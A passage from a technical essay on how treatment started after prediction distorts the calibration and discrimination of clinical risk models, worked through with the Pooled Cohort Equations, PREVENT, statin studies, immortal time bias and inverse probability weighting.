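If treatment is random, the calibration curve is a straight line from the origin that lies below the diagonal, with an O:E of 0.75 at every level of risk. If doctors treat higher-risk patients more often, the curve starts close to the diagonal and gradually flattens.

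With a strict threshold, the curve follows the diagonal up to 20%, drops to 10%, and then climbs at half its earlier slope, returning to 20% only when the predicted risk reaches 40%. Patients with a predicted risk of 35% therefore have the event less often than patients with a predicted risk of 19%. Few published plots would show this drop clearly, because analysts usually group patients or smooth the curve. In a group with predicted risks spread evenly from 15% to 25%, the average prediction is 20% and the observed rate is about 14%, which looks like an ordinary overestimate.

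Real treatment patterns are often mixed. In the American hospitals, doctors ordered drugs to prevent clots for 30% of patients in the lowest risk band, a growing share as risk rose towards the 0.75% threshold, and about 95% above it. If the drugs halved the risk, O:E would be 0.85 in the lowest band and about 0.53 above the threshold. Overall, Gunaratne and colleagues found that doctors followed the model for 96% of high-risk patients but only 63% of low-risk ones.

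A model's calibration curve can lie close to the diagonal even when its predictions of untreated risk are wrong. The Asian aspirin trial offered the drug to women whose predicted risk was at least 1 in 100. Lin and colleagues divided the 2,919 who took it into five bands of predicted risk. The observed rate was within the predicted range in every band, so the model appeared well calibrated. In the lowest band, the predictions ran from 1% to 2%, and 1.5% of the women had the outcome. But if aspirin lowered the odds by 41%, the untreated rates would have been above the predicted range in three of the five bands. Either the model underestimates untreated risk or aspirin lowered these women's risk by less than the trial's average effect. Each of the three bands had only about 20 cases, so this is weak evidence for either explanation.

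### Why discrimination sometimes falls

A model's AUC depends on how widely its patients' risks differ. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, gives a formula for risks spread evenly from a to b with an average of m:

AUC = 1/2 + (b − a) ÷ (12·m·(1 − m))

If a model predicts every patient's untreated risk correctly and these risks are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, its AUC is 0.71. When a random half of patients start a treatment that halves their risk, the average risk at each level falls by a quarter. The risks then run from 0 to 30%, and the AUC is 0.70. Patients who had three times the risk of others still have three times the risk on average. The AUC falls slightly because of the (1 − m) in the formula, and the fall nearly disappears when events are rare. With untreated risks from 0 to 4%, the AUC falls from 0.670 to 0.669.

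Targeted treatment lowers the AUC more because it brings the treated patients' risks closer to everyone else's. The next table shows the three treatment patterns in the same cohort, whose untreated risks are spread evenly from 0 to 40%.

| Who starts treatment | Patients treated | Share of expected events | O:E | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| A random half | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
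| More patients as risk rises | 40% | 53% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Everyone above 20% | 50% | 75% | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The random and rising patterns have almost the same O:E but different AUCs, so reporting both gives some idea of how clinicians chose whom to treat. Treating patients above a threshold lowers the AUC most because it also puts patients in the wrong order. The model ranks a patient with a predicted risk of 21% above one at 19%, but after treatment the first has about half the second's risk. In the simulation by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, a threshold lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.59. In all these cases the model ranks patients by untreated risk as well as it did before.

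To work out how many expected events lie above a treatment threshold, an analyst needs the full distribution of predicted risks, which few studies publish. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Petkau (2024), in *Identification of distributions for risks based on the first moment and c-statistic*, prove that the average risk and the AUC determine this distribution for the families that statisticians normally use for risks, and they provide software to calculate it. In the invented cohort, if risks are evenly spread, an average of 20% and an AUC of 0.71 imply that they run from 0 to 40%, so patients above 20% account for 75% of the expected events. The analyst has to choose the family of distribution and use an AUC from patients without later treatment, since treatment would lower the AUC.

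A lower AUC can have causes other than treatment. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, the AUC for men fell from 0.845 to 0.814 as the researchers made predictions later in follow-up. They attribute the drop mainly to high-risk men having events early and leaving the cohort, so the remaining men were healthier and more alike.

Treatment may also affect the AUC less in practice than in theory. *Risk Assessment Models for Venous Thromboembolism in Medical Inpatients*, a Swiss study of four clot-risk scores, notes that preventive treatment may have made the scores look less accurate. But many high-risk patients in the cohort did not receive it and many low-risk patients did, which would have reduced the distortion.

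### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that all treated patients start treatment at the prediction time and continue to the horizon. A drug started five years into a ten-year horizon can't prevent events in the first five years, so the share e should count only the expected events that fall while patients are on treatment. If all the treated patients in the earlier example had started halfway through, and events were evenly spread over time, O:E would be about 0.90 instead of 0.79. Stopping treatment early also reduces e. Some treatments also work less well if started late. *Mapping Preeclampsia Risk Thresholds to Screen-Positive Rates in Routine First-Trimester Screening* (2026) cites pooled evidence that aspirin prevents early pre-eclampsia mainly when women start it by 16 weeks of pregnancy and take at least 100 mg a day.

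The relative risk reduction may also vary between patients. The formula still works if r is an average over the treated patients, weighted by their expected events, so the effect in high-risk patients counts most. Karungi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention*, pooled 17 trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs and found that the same fall in cholesterol gave a smaller relative benefit in trials with higher-risk participants. If this pattern holds for individual patients, an r from a trial in low-risk people would overstate the gap in a cohort where doctors treat mainly high-risk patients. The evidence is weaker than a comparison of high-risk and low-risk patients within the same trials, because the pooled trials differ in more than risk.

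Doctors also decide whom to treat using information that the model doesn't include. Suppose half the patients with a predicted risk of 20% really have a risk of 10% and the other half 30%, and doctors can tell them apart and treat only the second half. If the treatment halves the risk, the observed rate is 12.5%, whereas the formula gives 15%. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* gives a possible example from radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Patients whose cancer has spread further into the lymph nodes may be more likely to get proton therapy and more likely to have trouble swallowing afterwards, but the model doesn't include the spread, so its predictions for patients on proton therapy may be slightly too low.

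Patients often start several treatments. In a hypothetical example from Pajouheshnia and colleagues, people in a validation study take statins, change their habits or take aspirin. If two treatments each cut risk by 30% and their effects multiply, O:E can fall to 0.49 when everyone takes both. A third treatment with the same effect can lower it to 0.34. Several treatments together may therefore explain a gap too large for one to cause. When only some patients take each treatment, O:E also depends on how much the groups overlap. Suppose patients on one drug account for half the expected events, and so do patients on another. O:E is 0.70 if no patient takes both drugs, 0.72 if patients start them independently, and 0.75 if the same patients take both.

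A treatment can also change the chance of dying from something else before the predicted event. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (2026) finds that, for a model that predicts the spread of prostate cancer, the gap depends on how surgery affects other deaths as well as the cancer. A drug that prevents other deaths leaves more patients alive to have the predicted event. This offsets part of the drug's reduction of that event and raises O:E.

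If a treatment is harmful, r is negative and O:E rises above 1. A drug that raises risk by 20% in patients who account for half the expected events gives an O:E of 1.10. A harmful treatment can also raise the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case with one yes-or-no predictor, in which nobody was treated at first and doctors then treat everyone in the higher-risk group. The AUC falls if the treatment would lower risk in both groups, and stays the same or rises if it would raise risk in both. The AUC also falls if everyone was treated at first and doctors stop giving an effective treatment to the lower-risk group, because that group's risk rises towards the other's, even though patients are worse off.

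## Testing other explanations, with the cardiovascular risk equations as the case

Even when later treatment could explain a low O:E, the cause may be something else. The new cohort may differ in case mix, its researchers may have missed events or defined the outcome differently, the disease may have become rarer, or the model may be overfitted. Researchers have blamed most of these for the poor performance of the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), so the PCE make a good test case.

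The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the pooled cohort equations (PCE) in 2013 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke. Their 2018 guideline advised doctors to consider a statin at a predicted risk of 5% or more and to recommend one at 7.5% or more. The developers used five community studies with 24,626 participants (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023, *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*). The data came from the late 1960s to the early 1990s (Vassy, Lu and colleagues, 2020, *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs*). Few participants can have taken statins, so the PCE should roughly predict risk without them.

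In newer cohorts the PCE usually predict too many events. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* cites an early analysis in which Ridker and Cook found predictions 75% to 150% too high in three cohorts (O:E 0.57 to 0.40). Vassy and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 86 studies with an average overestimate of 41% (O:E 0.71), and an earlier study of American veterans in which the PCE predicted 63% more events than occurred (O:E 0.61).

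### Six causes and how to test them

| Cause | What it looks like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different case mix | AUC changes, but patients with the same predicted risk have the same event rate as before | Compare predicted and observed risk within bands of predicted risk |
| Missed events | Observed rates are too low by a similar proportion in every band | Link patients to hospital, insurance and death records, then recount |
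| Different outcome definition | The shortfall is in particular kinds of event | Recount with the developers' definition |
| Falling disease rates | O:E falls with the year patients entered, even among untreated patients | Add the date of entry to the model, with and without adjusting for treatment |
| Overfitting | Predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones | Test the model on patients from the same place and period who were left out of development |
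| Later treatment | The gap is widest where treatment is most common | Calculate the O:E that the treatment's effect in trials would produce |

Several causes can operate at once, and some, such as overfitting and targeted treatment, look alike on a calibration plot. An analyst therefore also needs to run the tests.

### Case mix

A cohort with more low-risk patients will have fewer events, but the model should also predict fewer. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2025) works out when this holds. It defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the way they produce their effects stays the same.

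In prognosis, the predictors usually cause the outcome or stand in for its causes. A specialist clinic may see older patients than a general practice, but a 60-year-old with a given blood pressure and cholesterol has the same risk in both. Calibration stays the same because it concerns the chance of the event given the predictors, while the AUC changes because it depends on how much the patients differ from each other. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms that the model uses. If the disease is more common in the new clinic, sick and healthy patients each have the same symptoms as before, so the AUC stays the same and calibration changes.

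The proof for prognosis assumes that the model was perfectly calibrated for every combination of predictors, and that every kind of patient in the new cohort also appeared in the old one. If a model overestimates risk only in the elderly, its average calibration will look worse in an older cohort. Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The change in AUC between the original study and the validation had about eight times the variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which fits the theory. But only 16 validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so he could not test the theory's claim about calibration, which matters most here.

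This result weakens one common explanation for the PCE's errors. Khan and colleagues list changes in smoking and falling cholesterol among the reasons that the PCE can overestimate risk. Smoking and cholesterol are both predictors in the equations, so if fewer patients smoke when the prediction is made, the PCE predict fewer events and calibration should hold. These trends can cause overestimation only through changes after the prediction, for example if smokers now quit sooner than they did in the 1980s.

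Factors missing from a model can also make its predictions wrong. *Performance of the pooled cohort equation in South Asians* (Mantri, Merchant and colleagues, 2022) tested the PCE on 1,835 South Asian members of Kaiser Permanente in northern California, a health system that both insures and treats its members. Among those with a predicted risk below 5%, the average prediction was 1.8%, but 4.9% had an event. South Asians have a higher risk than their age, blood pressure and cholesterol suggest, and the PCE have no equation for them, so doctors use the one for white Americans.

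Volunteers for long studies may be healthier than their measurements suggest, so a model that is accurate for the general population would overestimate their risk. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on the records of a whole health system, where nobody had to volunteer. The PCE also overestimated risk in the Kaiser study described below, which used such records, although everyone in that study had health insurance.

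### Missed events and different definitions

If a study misses events at random, its observed rates will be too low by the same proportion at every level of risk. Results from the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of postmenopausal women, fit this pattern. Researchers compared the PCE's predictions for 19,995 women with the events that investigators confirmed from medical records over about ten years.

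| Predicted risk band | Predicted | Observed | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 0.61 |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 0.71 |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.7% | 5.3% | 0.61 |
| 10% or more | 18.2% | 12.4% | 0.68 |

Adjusting for the women's changing use of statins and aspirin made little difference. For the women aged 65 or older who were enrolled in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, the researchers then added events from its payment claims. Observed rates rose to 3.8%, 7.1%, 8.3% and 18.9%, compared with predictions of 4.3%, 6.4%, 8.7% and 18.7%. Missed events explained nearly the whole gap in these women. Adding the claims may have overcorrected slightly, because hospital billing codes can include events that a reviewer would have rejected. The test did not cover younger women.

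In the Women's Health Study, by contrast, the researchers thought missed events were unlikely to explain the overestimate. *Further insight into the cardiovascular risk calculator* (2014) reports on 27,542 American women aged 45 to 79, all free of major illness when they joined between 1992 and 1995. The PCE predicted that 3.6% would have an event in ten years, and 2.2% did, an O:E of 0.61. The researchers' reasons were that the follow-up rate was 97.2% and that the study would have needed about 60% more events to match the predictions.

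Given the Medicare result, a high follow-up rate alone can't rule out missed events, because a study can stay in contact with women without recording all their heart attacks and strokes. But early departures don't explain the gap. According to *Reclassification calibration test for censored survival data*, 36.6% of the women had less than ten years of follow-up, but only 1.4% had less than eight. The missing time is less than a tenth of the total, far too little to account for 60% more events.

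Even with complete records, a study can undercount events if it defines them more narrowly than the equations do. The PCE predict strokes of any kind. Vassy and colleagues, who tested the equations on 1,672,336 patients of the Veterans Affairs health system, counted only ischaemic strokes, which are caused by a blockage rather than bleeding. They also used an algorithm to estimate the probability that each patient had had a heart attack or stroke, and counted only patients with a probability above about 0.77. They chose this cutoff so that at least 90% of the counted events would be real, but it also excludes real events with weaker evidence. The PCE overestimated five-year risk in Black and white men and women. Some of that overestimate must come from how the team counted events, and they could measure how much by recounting with all strokes and a lower cutoff.

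### Falling disease rates

If heart disease becomes less common over time, a model built on old data will overestimate risk for new patients whether or not they are treated. Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020) tested this in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, using the records of 3,855,660 people in England who had never taken a statin before entering the cohort.

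A model with the same predictors as QRISK3, built on people who entered the cohort between 1998 and 2009, gave five-year predictions that were well calibrated for that group but much too high for people who entered from 2010 to 2015. Refitting the model with the date of entry as an extra predictor lowered the average predicted risk in the later group by about a third, from 1.28% to 0.83% for women and from 1.91% to 1.27% for men, and removed most of the overestimation.

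More people may have started statins over these years, which could have produced the same trend. To check, the researchers used a marginal structural model to estimate what would have happened if nobody had started the drug. They updated the data on each patient's health and statin use every six months. They gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition, so that in the weighted data the decision to start statins no longer depended on how the patient's health had changed. They then repeated the comparison using the estimated risks without statins.

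| | Reduction from adding the date of entry, ordinary model | Same, with statins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 35.7% | 33.2% |
| Men | 33.3% | 32.7% |

Statins therefore explain very little of the trend. Pate and colleagues note that simple arithmetic could have shown this, because only 1% to 2% of the population started a statin each year. Those who did were probably at higher risk than average, but even if they accounted for 30% of events and statins cut their risk by 25%, total expected events would fall by only 7.5%.

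The cause of the trend is less clear. The study covered only statins, so blood-pressure drugs may have contributed, as may changes in how doctors recorded heart disease. Much of the data was also missing, including the cholesterol ratio for 57% to 71% of people. The researchers wanted the analysis repeated on another database before anyone changed the models in use. In an earlier paper from the same group, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, allowing for the trend moved 56% of patients in a 2016 cohort from above the 10% threshold for statins to below it.

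The PCE's data are older than QRISK3's, so falling disease rates probably matter at least as much for the PCE. The Women's Health Study team found that neither treatment nor missed events explained the gap between predicted and observed risk, and also suggested that patterns of risk had changed in newer populations.

### Overfitting

The PCE are four separate equations, for Black and white men and women. The smallest group in the data, Black men, had only 1,647 people, so some overfitting is likely. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the PCE were overfitted in a validation on a national survey. But an overfitted model predicts too little risk for people at low risk, and in the Women's Health Study the PCE overestimated most in the risk bands below 7.5%, where they predicted nearly twice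 as many events as were observed.

Vassy and colleagues kept the PCE's predictors but re-estimated their weights from the veterans' data. If the original weights had been mostly noise, the new ones should have ranked patients much better. The AUC rose only from 0.66 to 0.67 for white men and from 0.78 to 0.80 for white women, and did not change for Black men. Refitting did improve calibration. So the PCE rank patients about as well as these predictors allow, and their main fault is that they predict too much risk.

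### What statins can explain

To test later treatment, an analyst needs the treatment's relative risk reduction, r. In Pate and colleagues' models, starting a statin multiplied the rate of cardiovascular events by 0.71 to 0.81. They compared this with the trial results behind England's national guideline and found reasonable agreement, though the trials reported separate outcomes such as heart attack and stroke where the models combined them. This puts r at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. (The models may flatter statins slightly, because the researchers ignored any statin that a patient started in the six months before an event.)

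If everyone started a statin on the day of the prediction and kept taking it, O:E would fall to between 0.70 and 0.80, the limit of 1 − r. Most of the published ratios for the PCE are lower than that, including the 0.61 in the Women's Health Study. The study team estimated what would have happened if no woman had taken a statin or had a procedure to reopen a blocked coronary artery, allowing for the fact that doctors treated women at higher risk more often. The ratio of predicted to observed events fell from at least 1.90 to at least 1.80 in the two lower risk bands, and from over 1.40 to over 1.30 in the two upper bands. Treatment increased with risk, so if it were the main cause, the overestimation should have been worst in the upper bands, but it was worse in the lower ones.

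Among the veterans, 18.7% had a statin prescription at the start and 53.8% had one at some point in the next five years. Vassy and colleagues consider this a likely major reason for the low event rate. They estimated that veterans taking statins at the start had 7% fewer events and 25% fewer cardiovascular deaths. This probably understates the effect, since many of the comparison group soon started statins too, and doctors tend to give them to people at higher risk. But even if r were 0.3 and every veteran took a statin, statins alone could not lower O:E to the 0.61 found in the earlier study of the same health system.

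### The Kaiser study

Lee and colleagues made the strongest case that statins explain the overestimation. They followed 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente in southern California, aged 40 to 75, who had a cholesterol test in 2013. None had diabetes, a previous heart attack or stroke, or a statin prescription in the two years before the test. By the end of 2023, 6,528 had had a heart attack or stroke or had died of coronary heart disease. Pharmacy records showed that 48.8% had filled at least one statin prescription.

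The team tested both the PCE and their replacement, the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023. The PCE predicted far too many events. In their top band, a predicted risk of 10% or more, the average prediction was 16.8%, but 8.0% of patients had an event. PREVENT was close, predicting 12.0% in its own top band, where 11.6% had an event.

The results reversed when the team split patients by statin use. In the PCE's top band, patients who never took a statin had a predicted risk of 17.0% and an observed risk of 13.3%, much closer than before. Those who took one had a predicted risk of 16.7% and an observed risk of 6.0%. PREVENT now appeared to underestimate risk. Never-treated patients in its top band had a predicted risk of 12.1% and an observed risk of 17.5%. In the band from 7.5% to 10%, the predicted risk was 8.6% and the observed risk was 13.5%.

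Lee and colleagues concluded that the PCE better reflect a patient's risk without a statin, and that doctors who rely on PREVENT alone to decide on statins may undertreat people. They acknowledge that doctors and patients decided who started a statin, so treated and untreated patients probably differed in ways that the equations miss. They add that their records may contain misclassified or unconfirmed events, and that one insured population in California may not represent people elsewhere.

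The size of the apparent statin effect suggests a more serious problem. In the PCE's top band, patients who took a statin had 55% fewer events than those who did not (6.0% against 13.3%), though their predicted risk was nearly the same. Trials suggest a reduction of 20% to 30%. Most statin users were not taking the drug consistently, since only 11.3% of those in the cohort had it for more than 80% of their follow-up. The top band's O:E of 0.48 is also far below the limit of 0.70. Judging from the event counts and rates, about 73% of patients in that band took a statin, so statins would have had to cut risk by about 72% to lower O:E to 0.48 on their own.

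### Grouping patients by what happened later

The problem is how the study decided who was treated. It counted patients as treated if they filled a statin prescription between the test and the end of follow-up. Follow-up ended when a patient had an event, so someone who had a heart attack after six months had only six months to join the treated group, while someone who stayed well had ten years. This creates immortal time bias, because everyone in the treated group had to stay free of an event until they started the drug.

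Comparing patients who ever started a drug with those who never did can make a useless drug look powerful. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of an event over ten years, with events spread evenly over that time. Of these, 700 are due to start a drug that does nothing, on dates also spread evenly over the ten years. Seventy of the 700 will have an event, half of them before their start date. Those 35 patients never start the drug, so they count as never treated.

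| | Patients | Events | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 665 | 35 | 5.3% |
| Never took it | 335 | 65 | 19.4% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

The drug appears to cut risk by 73%. An analyst who estimated untreated risk from the never-treated patients would get 19.4% and would reject a model that correctly predicted 10%.

A much milder version of this would explain the Kaiser figures. Suppose statins cut risk by 25% and the patients who later took them had the same untreated risk as the others. The observed 6.0% and 13.3% would then appear if about 470 of the 1,443 events in the never-treated group happened to people who would otherwise have started a statin later. That would happen if patients started a statin an average of about 20 months after their cholesterol test. Real differences between the groups probably also played a part. People who agree to take a preventive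 drug may look after themselves better in other ways, which would widen the gap, while doctors' preference for treating higher-risk patients would narrow it.

Mantri and colleagues' study shows the opposite error. Among South Asian patients with a predicted risk below 5%, 7.8% of those who started a statin during follow-up had an event, against 2.1% of those who never took one. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that statins nearly quadrupled the risk. Doctors may have prescribed statins to the patients at highest risk. But patients also usually receive a statin after a heart attack, and the study describes no rule for ignoring prescriptions that came after the event. If the study counted them, many patients were in the treated group because they had already had a heart attack.

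Grouping patients by prescriptions they receive after the prediction time can push the result in either direction, depending on whether the count stops at the event. The general rule is to group patients only by what was known at the prediction time, and to treat anything that happens later as a variable that changes over time.

Lee and colleagues' cohort has a second selection effect of this kind, because they excluded members with less than ten years of follow-up unless the member had died. For example, they would have dropped someone who moved away in good health after five years but kept someone who died of a heart attack at that point. The exclusion makes the observed rates too high in every group, by an unknown amount.

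### Estimating the untreated risk without comparing the groups

The study's event counts can still give a rough answer. As before, dividing the treated patients' events by 1 − r and adding the other patients' events gives the number expected without the drug, even if the two groups differ. For the PCE's top band, if r is 0.25, the 1,779 events in treated patients become 2,372. Adding the 1,443 events in the other patients gives 3,815 events among about 40,300 patients, a risk of 9.5%.

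The timing problem doesn't affect this calculation. Every event in the treated group happened after the patient started a statin, and a heart attack that happened before a patient started one correctly counts as an untreated event. The table shows the results for r from 0.2 to 0.3.

| Predicted risk band | Predicted | Observed, everyone | Observed, never treated | Estimated risk without statins |
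|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PCE** | | | | |
| Below 5% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.6–1.7% |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 4.0–4.2% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 5.0–5.4% |
| 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% | 9.1–9.9% |
| **PREVENT** | | | | |
| Below 5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.1–2.3% |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 5.9–6.4% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 9.2–10.0% |
| 10% or more | 12.0% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 13.3–14.5% |

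(Lee and colleagues print 8.2% for never-treated patients in PREVENT's second band, but this falls outside their own confidence interval of 8.6% to 9.9%. Their event counts imply about 9.2%.)

On these figures, the PCE overestimate the risk without statins in every band, and by about 70% or more in the top one. Statins account for at most about a fifth of the gap in the top band. The rest must come from a mixture of falling disease rates, other treatments such as blood-pressure drugs, and a population healthier than its measurements suggest. Missed events are a less likely cause than in the Women's Health Initiative, because Kaiser has both the hospital records and the insurance claims. However, the study counted only the main diagnosis for each hospital stay, so it would have missed a heart attack in someone admitted for another reason.

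Below a risk of 7.5%, PREVENT's predictions are close to the estimated risk without statins. Above that, they are too low by about 7% to 21%, whereas the comparison with never-treated patients suggested 45% to 57%. The estimates of risk without statins are probably somewhat high, because many patients took their statins irregularly and the exclusions inflated the event rates. But they don't adjust for other preventive drugs, so a doctor who wanted the risk without any preventive drugs would need a higher figure.

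PREVENT also looks better than the PCE when Lee and colleagues adjust for deaths from other causes. Never-treated patients in PREVENT's top band had an adjusted risk of 12.7%, against a predicted 12.1%, while those in the PCE's top band had an adjusted risk of 10.2%, against a predicted 17.0%.

### The case for PREVENT and the case against it

PREVENT's developers used much newer and larger datasets than the PCE's developers did. They drew on 25 datasets with about 3.3 million people and tested the equations on another 3.3 million, according to HealthDay's *AHA* (2023). The equations include kidney function, leave out race and adjust for deaths from other causes. They have usually outperformed the PCE in other researchers' tests. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, found that they did so in 361,778 primary care patients,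 overall and among racial and ethnic groups. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, found better calibration and discrimination than the PCE for deaths in a national survey.

These results mostly show that PREVENT predicts risk under current care well, but a doctor deciding on a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists statin treatment at the time of prediction among the inputs. But the developers did not fully account for statins that people started later, as Lee and colleagues point out, so the predictions include some of the drugs' benefit even when the doctor enters "no" for statins. The average follow-up in PREVENT's data was only 4.8 years, which gave later treatment less time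 to lower the event rates and may be one reason the error in the Kaiser cohort was modest.

PREVENT's calibration also varies between places. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) describes a study in which PREVENT was better calibrated than the PCE at Penn in Philadelphia, but worse at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Mount Sinai in New York. One good result in California therefore doesn't show that PREVENT is well calibrated at hospitals elsewhere.

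The main worry about PREVENT was that its lower predictions would deprive people of statins. At the old thresholds, 17.3 million American adults would have lost their eligibility, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ASCVD Risk Estimates Using the PREVENT Equations* (2024). But the 2026 guideline, which replaced the PCE with PREVENT, also lowered the thresholds. Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that it recommends a statin from a predicted risk of 5% and lists one as reasonable from 3%, after a discussion between doctor and patient. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% below the PCE's, and a threshold of 3% on PREVENT covers a similar number of adults as 5% on the PCE. The lower thresholds answer much of Lee and colleagues' concern about undertreatment, which they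 based on the older guideline.

*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied the old and new rules to 6,098 adults followed for about ten years. The old rules recommended statins for 55.2% of them and the new rules for 50.4%. Of those who lost the recommendation, 4.9% went on to have a heart attack or stroke, compared with 6.0% of the whole cohort.

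The guideline bases its 3% threshold on trials of statins in people without heart disease, where the benefits outweighed the harms once the ten-year event rate reached 3%. Whether PREVENT suits that threshold depends on how well it predicts risk without statins at around 3% to 5%. It seems to have done so fairly well in the Kaiser cohort, where the average prediction for people below 5% was 2.3% and their estimated risk without statins was 2.1% to 2.3%. The case against PREVENT is stronger for people above 7.5%, but the guideline already recommends a statin for them, so underestimating their risk would mainly affect how strong a statin they receive.

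## Measuring calibration against untreated risk

The patients who never took a statin did not represent the rest of the Kaiser cohort well. To test a model of untreated risk, researchers need to estimate how many events the whole cohort would have had if nobody had started the treatment, then divide that estimate by the number of events the model predicted. Researchers can estimate the untreated events with several methods, which rely on different assumptions and so can be checked against each other.

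### An invented cohort

Suppose a model correctly predicts an untreated risk of 10% for 600 patients and 40% for another 400. Clinicians then give a drug that halves risk to 100 patients in the low-risk group and 300 in the high-risk group.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Treated | Events, treated | Events, untreated | Events predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 100 | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| 40% | 400 | 300 | 60 | 40 | 160 |
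| All | 1,000 | 400 | 65 | 90 | 220 |

An analyst who ignores the treatment finds 155 events against 220 predicted, an O:E of 0.70.

### Dropping the treated patients

The simplest correction is to exclude everyone who started the drug and test the model on the rest. That leaves 600 patients with 90 events, and the model predicted 90, so O:E is 1.00.

Dropping the treated patients gives the right O:E here only because the model is right in both risk groups. High-risk patients made up 40% of the cohort but make up only 17% of those left, so an error in their predictions has less effect on the O:E. If their true untreated risk were 30%, the whole cohort would have had 180 events without the drug, and the correct O:E would be 0.82. Dropping the treated patients gives 80 events against 90 predicted, or 0.89. It also lowers the AUC, which would be 0.71 if nobody had taken the drug but is 0.66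 among the patients left, because they are more alike. Dropping is safe if clinicians in effect chose whom to treat at random, and the only drawback is then a smaller sample.

Dropping patients who start treatment during follow-up also introduces the immortal time bias seen in the Kaiser study. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (2018) compared two cardiovascular models built on the records of 2,974,812 British patients, only one of which allowed for statins that patients started later. Among patients who never started a statin, that model had an almost perfect calibration intercept of 0.003. The other had an intercept of 0.110, so it predicted odds about 10% too low. But Keogh and van Geloven say this check is prone to selection bias. In their simulations, testing on never-treated patients made a correct model look miscalibrated. For a model that did overestimate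 risk, the same check gave an O:E that was too high, which hid part of the error.

### Weighting the untreated patients

Inverse probability weighting also removes the treated patients, but it counts some of the untreated ones more heavily so that together they stand in for everyone. The steps are:

1. In the validation data, estimate each patient's chance of starting the treatment. Use the model's predictors and anything else on record that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome.
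2. Give each untreated patient a weight of 1 divided by their chance of staying untreated.
3. Remove the treated patients.
4. Divide the weighted events by the weighted predictions, for the whole cohort and within bands of predicted risk.

In the example, 500 of the 600 low-risk patients went untreated, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 600/500 = 1.2. In the high-risk group, 100 of the 400 patients went untreated, so each gets a weight of 400/100 = 4. The weighted events are 50 × 1.2 + 40 × 4 = 220, and O:E is 1.00. If the high-risk patients' true untreated risk were 30%, the same weights would give 180 events and the correct O:E of 0.82.

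If an analyst skips step 3 and instead weights the treated patients by 1 divided by their chance of treatment, the O:E is 0.75. Weighting both groups makes the data resemble a trial in which half the patients took the drug, so the observed risk still includes half the drug's effect.

The variables in step 1 do not have to be in the prediction model. Boyer and colleagues stress this because developers usually choose predictors that are easy to collect in a clinic, and those may not include everything that influenced the treatment decision. Researchers can collect more variables for the validation study than doctors enter into the model.

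Weighting reduces precision. The 600 untreated patients provide about as much information as 431 equally weighted ones, and the standard error of O:E is 0.10, compared with 0.06 if all 1,000 had gone untreated. A correct model could therefore easily have a weighted O:E of 0.85 in a cohort of this size.

### Where weighting breaks down

Weighting needs the assumptions of positivity and no unmeasured confounding, and the example shows what happens without them.

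Positivity fails if clinicians treat all 400 high-risk patients, because no untreated ones remain to weight. If they treat 395, the other five each get a weight of 80, so one extra heart attack among those five adds 80 events to the weighted total and raises O:E by 0.36. Analysts often cap extreme weights to prevent this, but the capped weights no longer fully represent the high-risk group. It is more honest to report calibration only for the range of risk in which a reasonable number of patients went untreated.

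Now suppose that clinicians again treat 300 of the high-risk patients, but choose the sickest, using signs that nobody records. These 300 have an untreated risk of 45%, and the 100 left untreated have a risk of 25%. The average untreated risk is still 40%, so the model is still right. The 100 untreated patients have 25 events, which become 100 after weighting by 4. Adding 60 from the low-risk group gives 160 events against 220 predicted, an O:E of 0.73. An analyst who carried out every step correctly would still conclude that the model overestimates risk.

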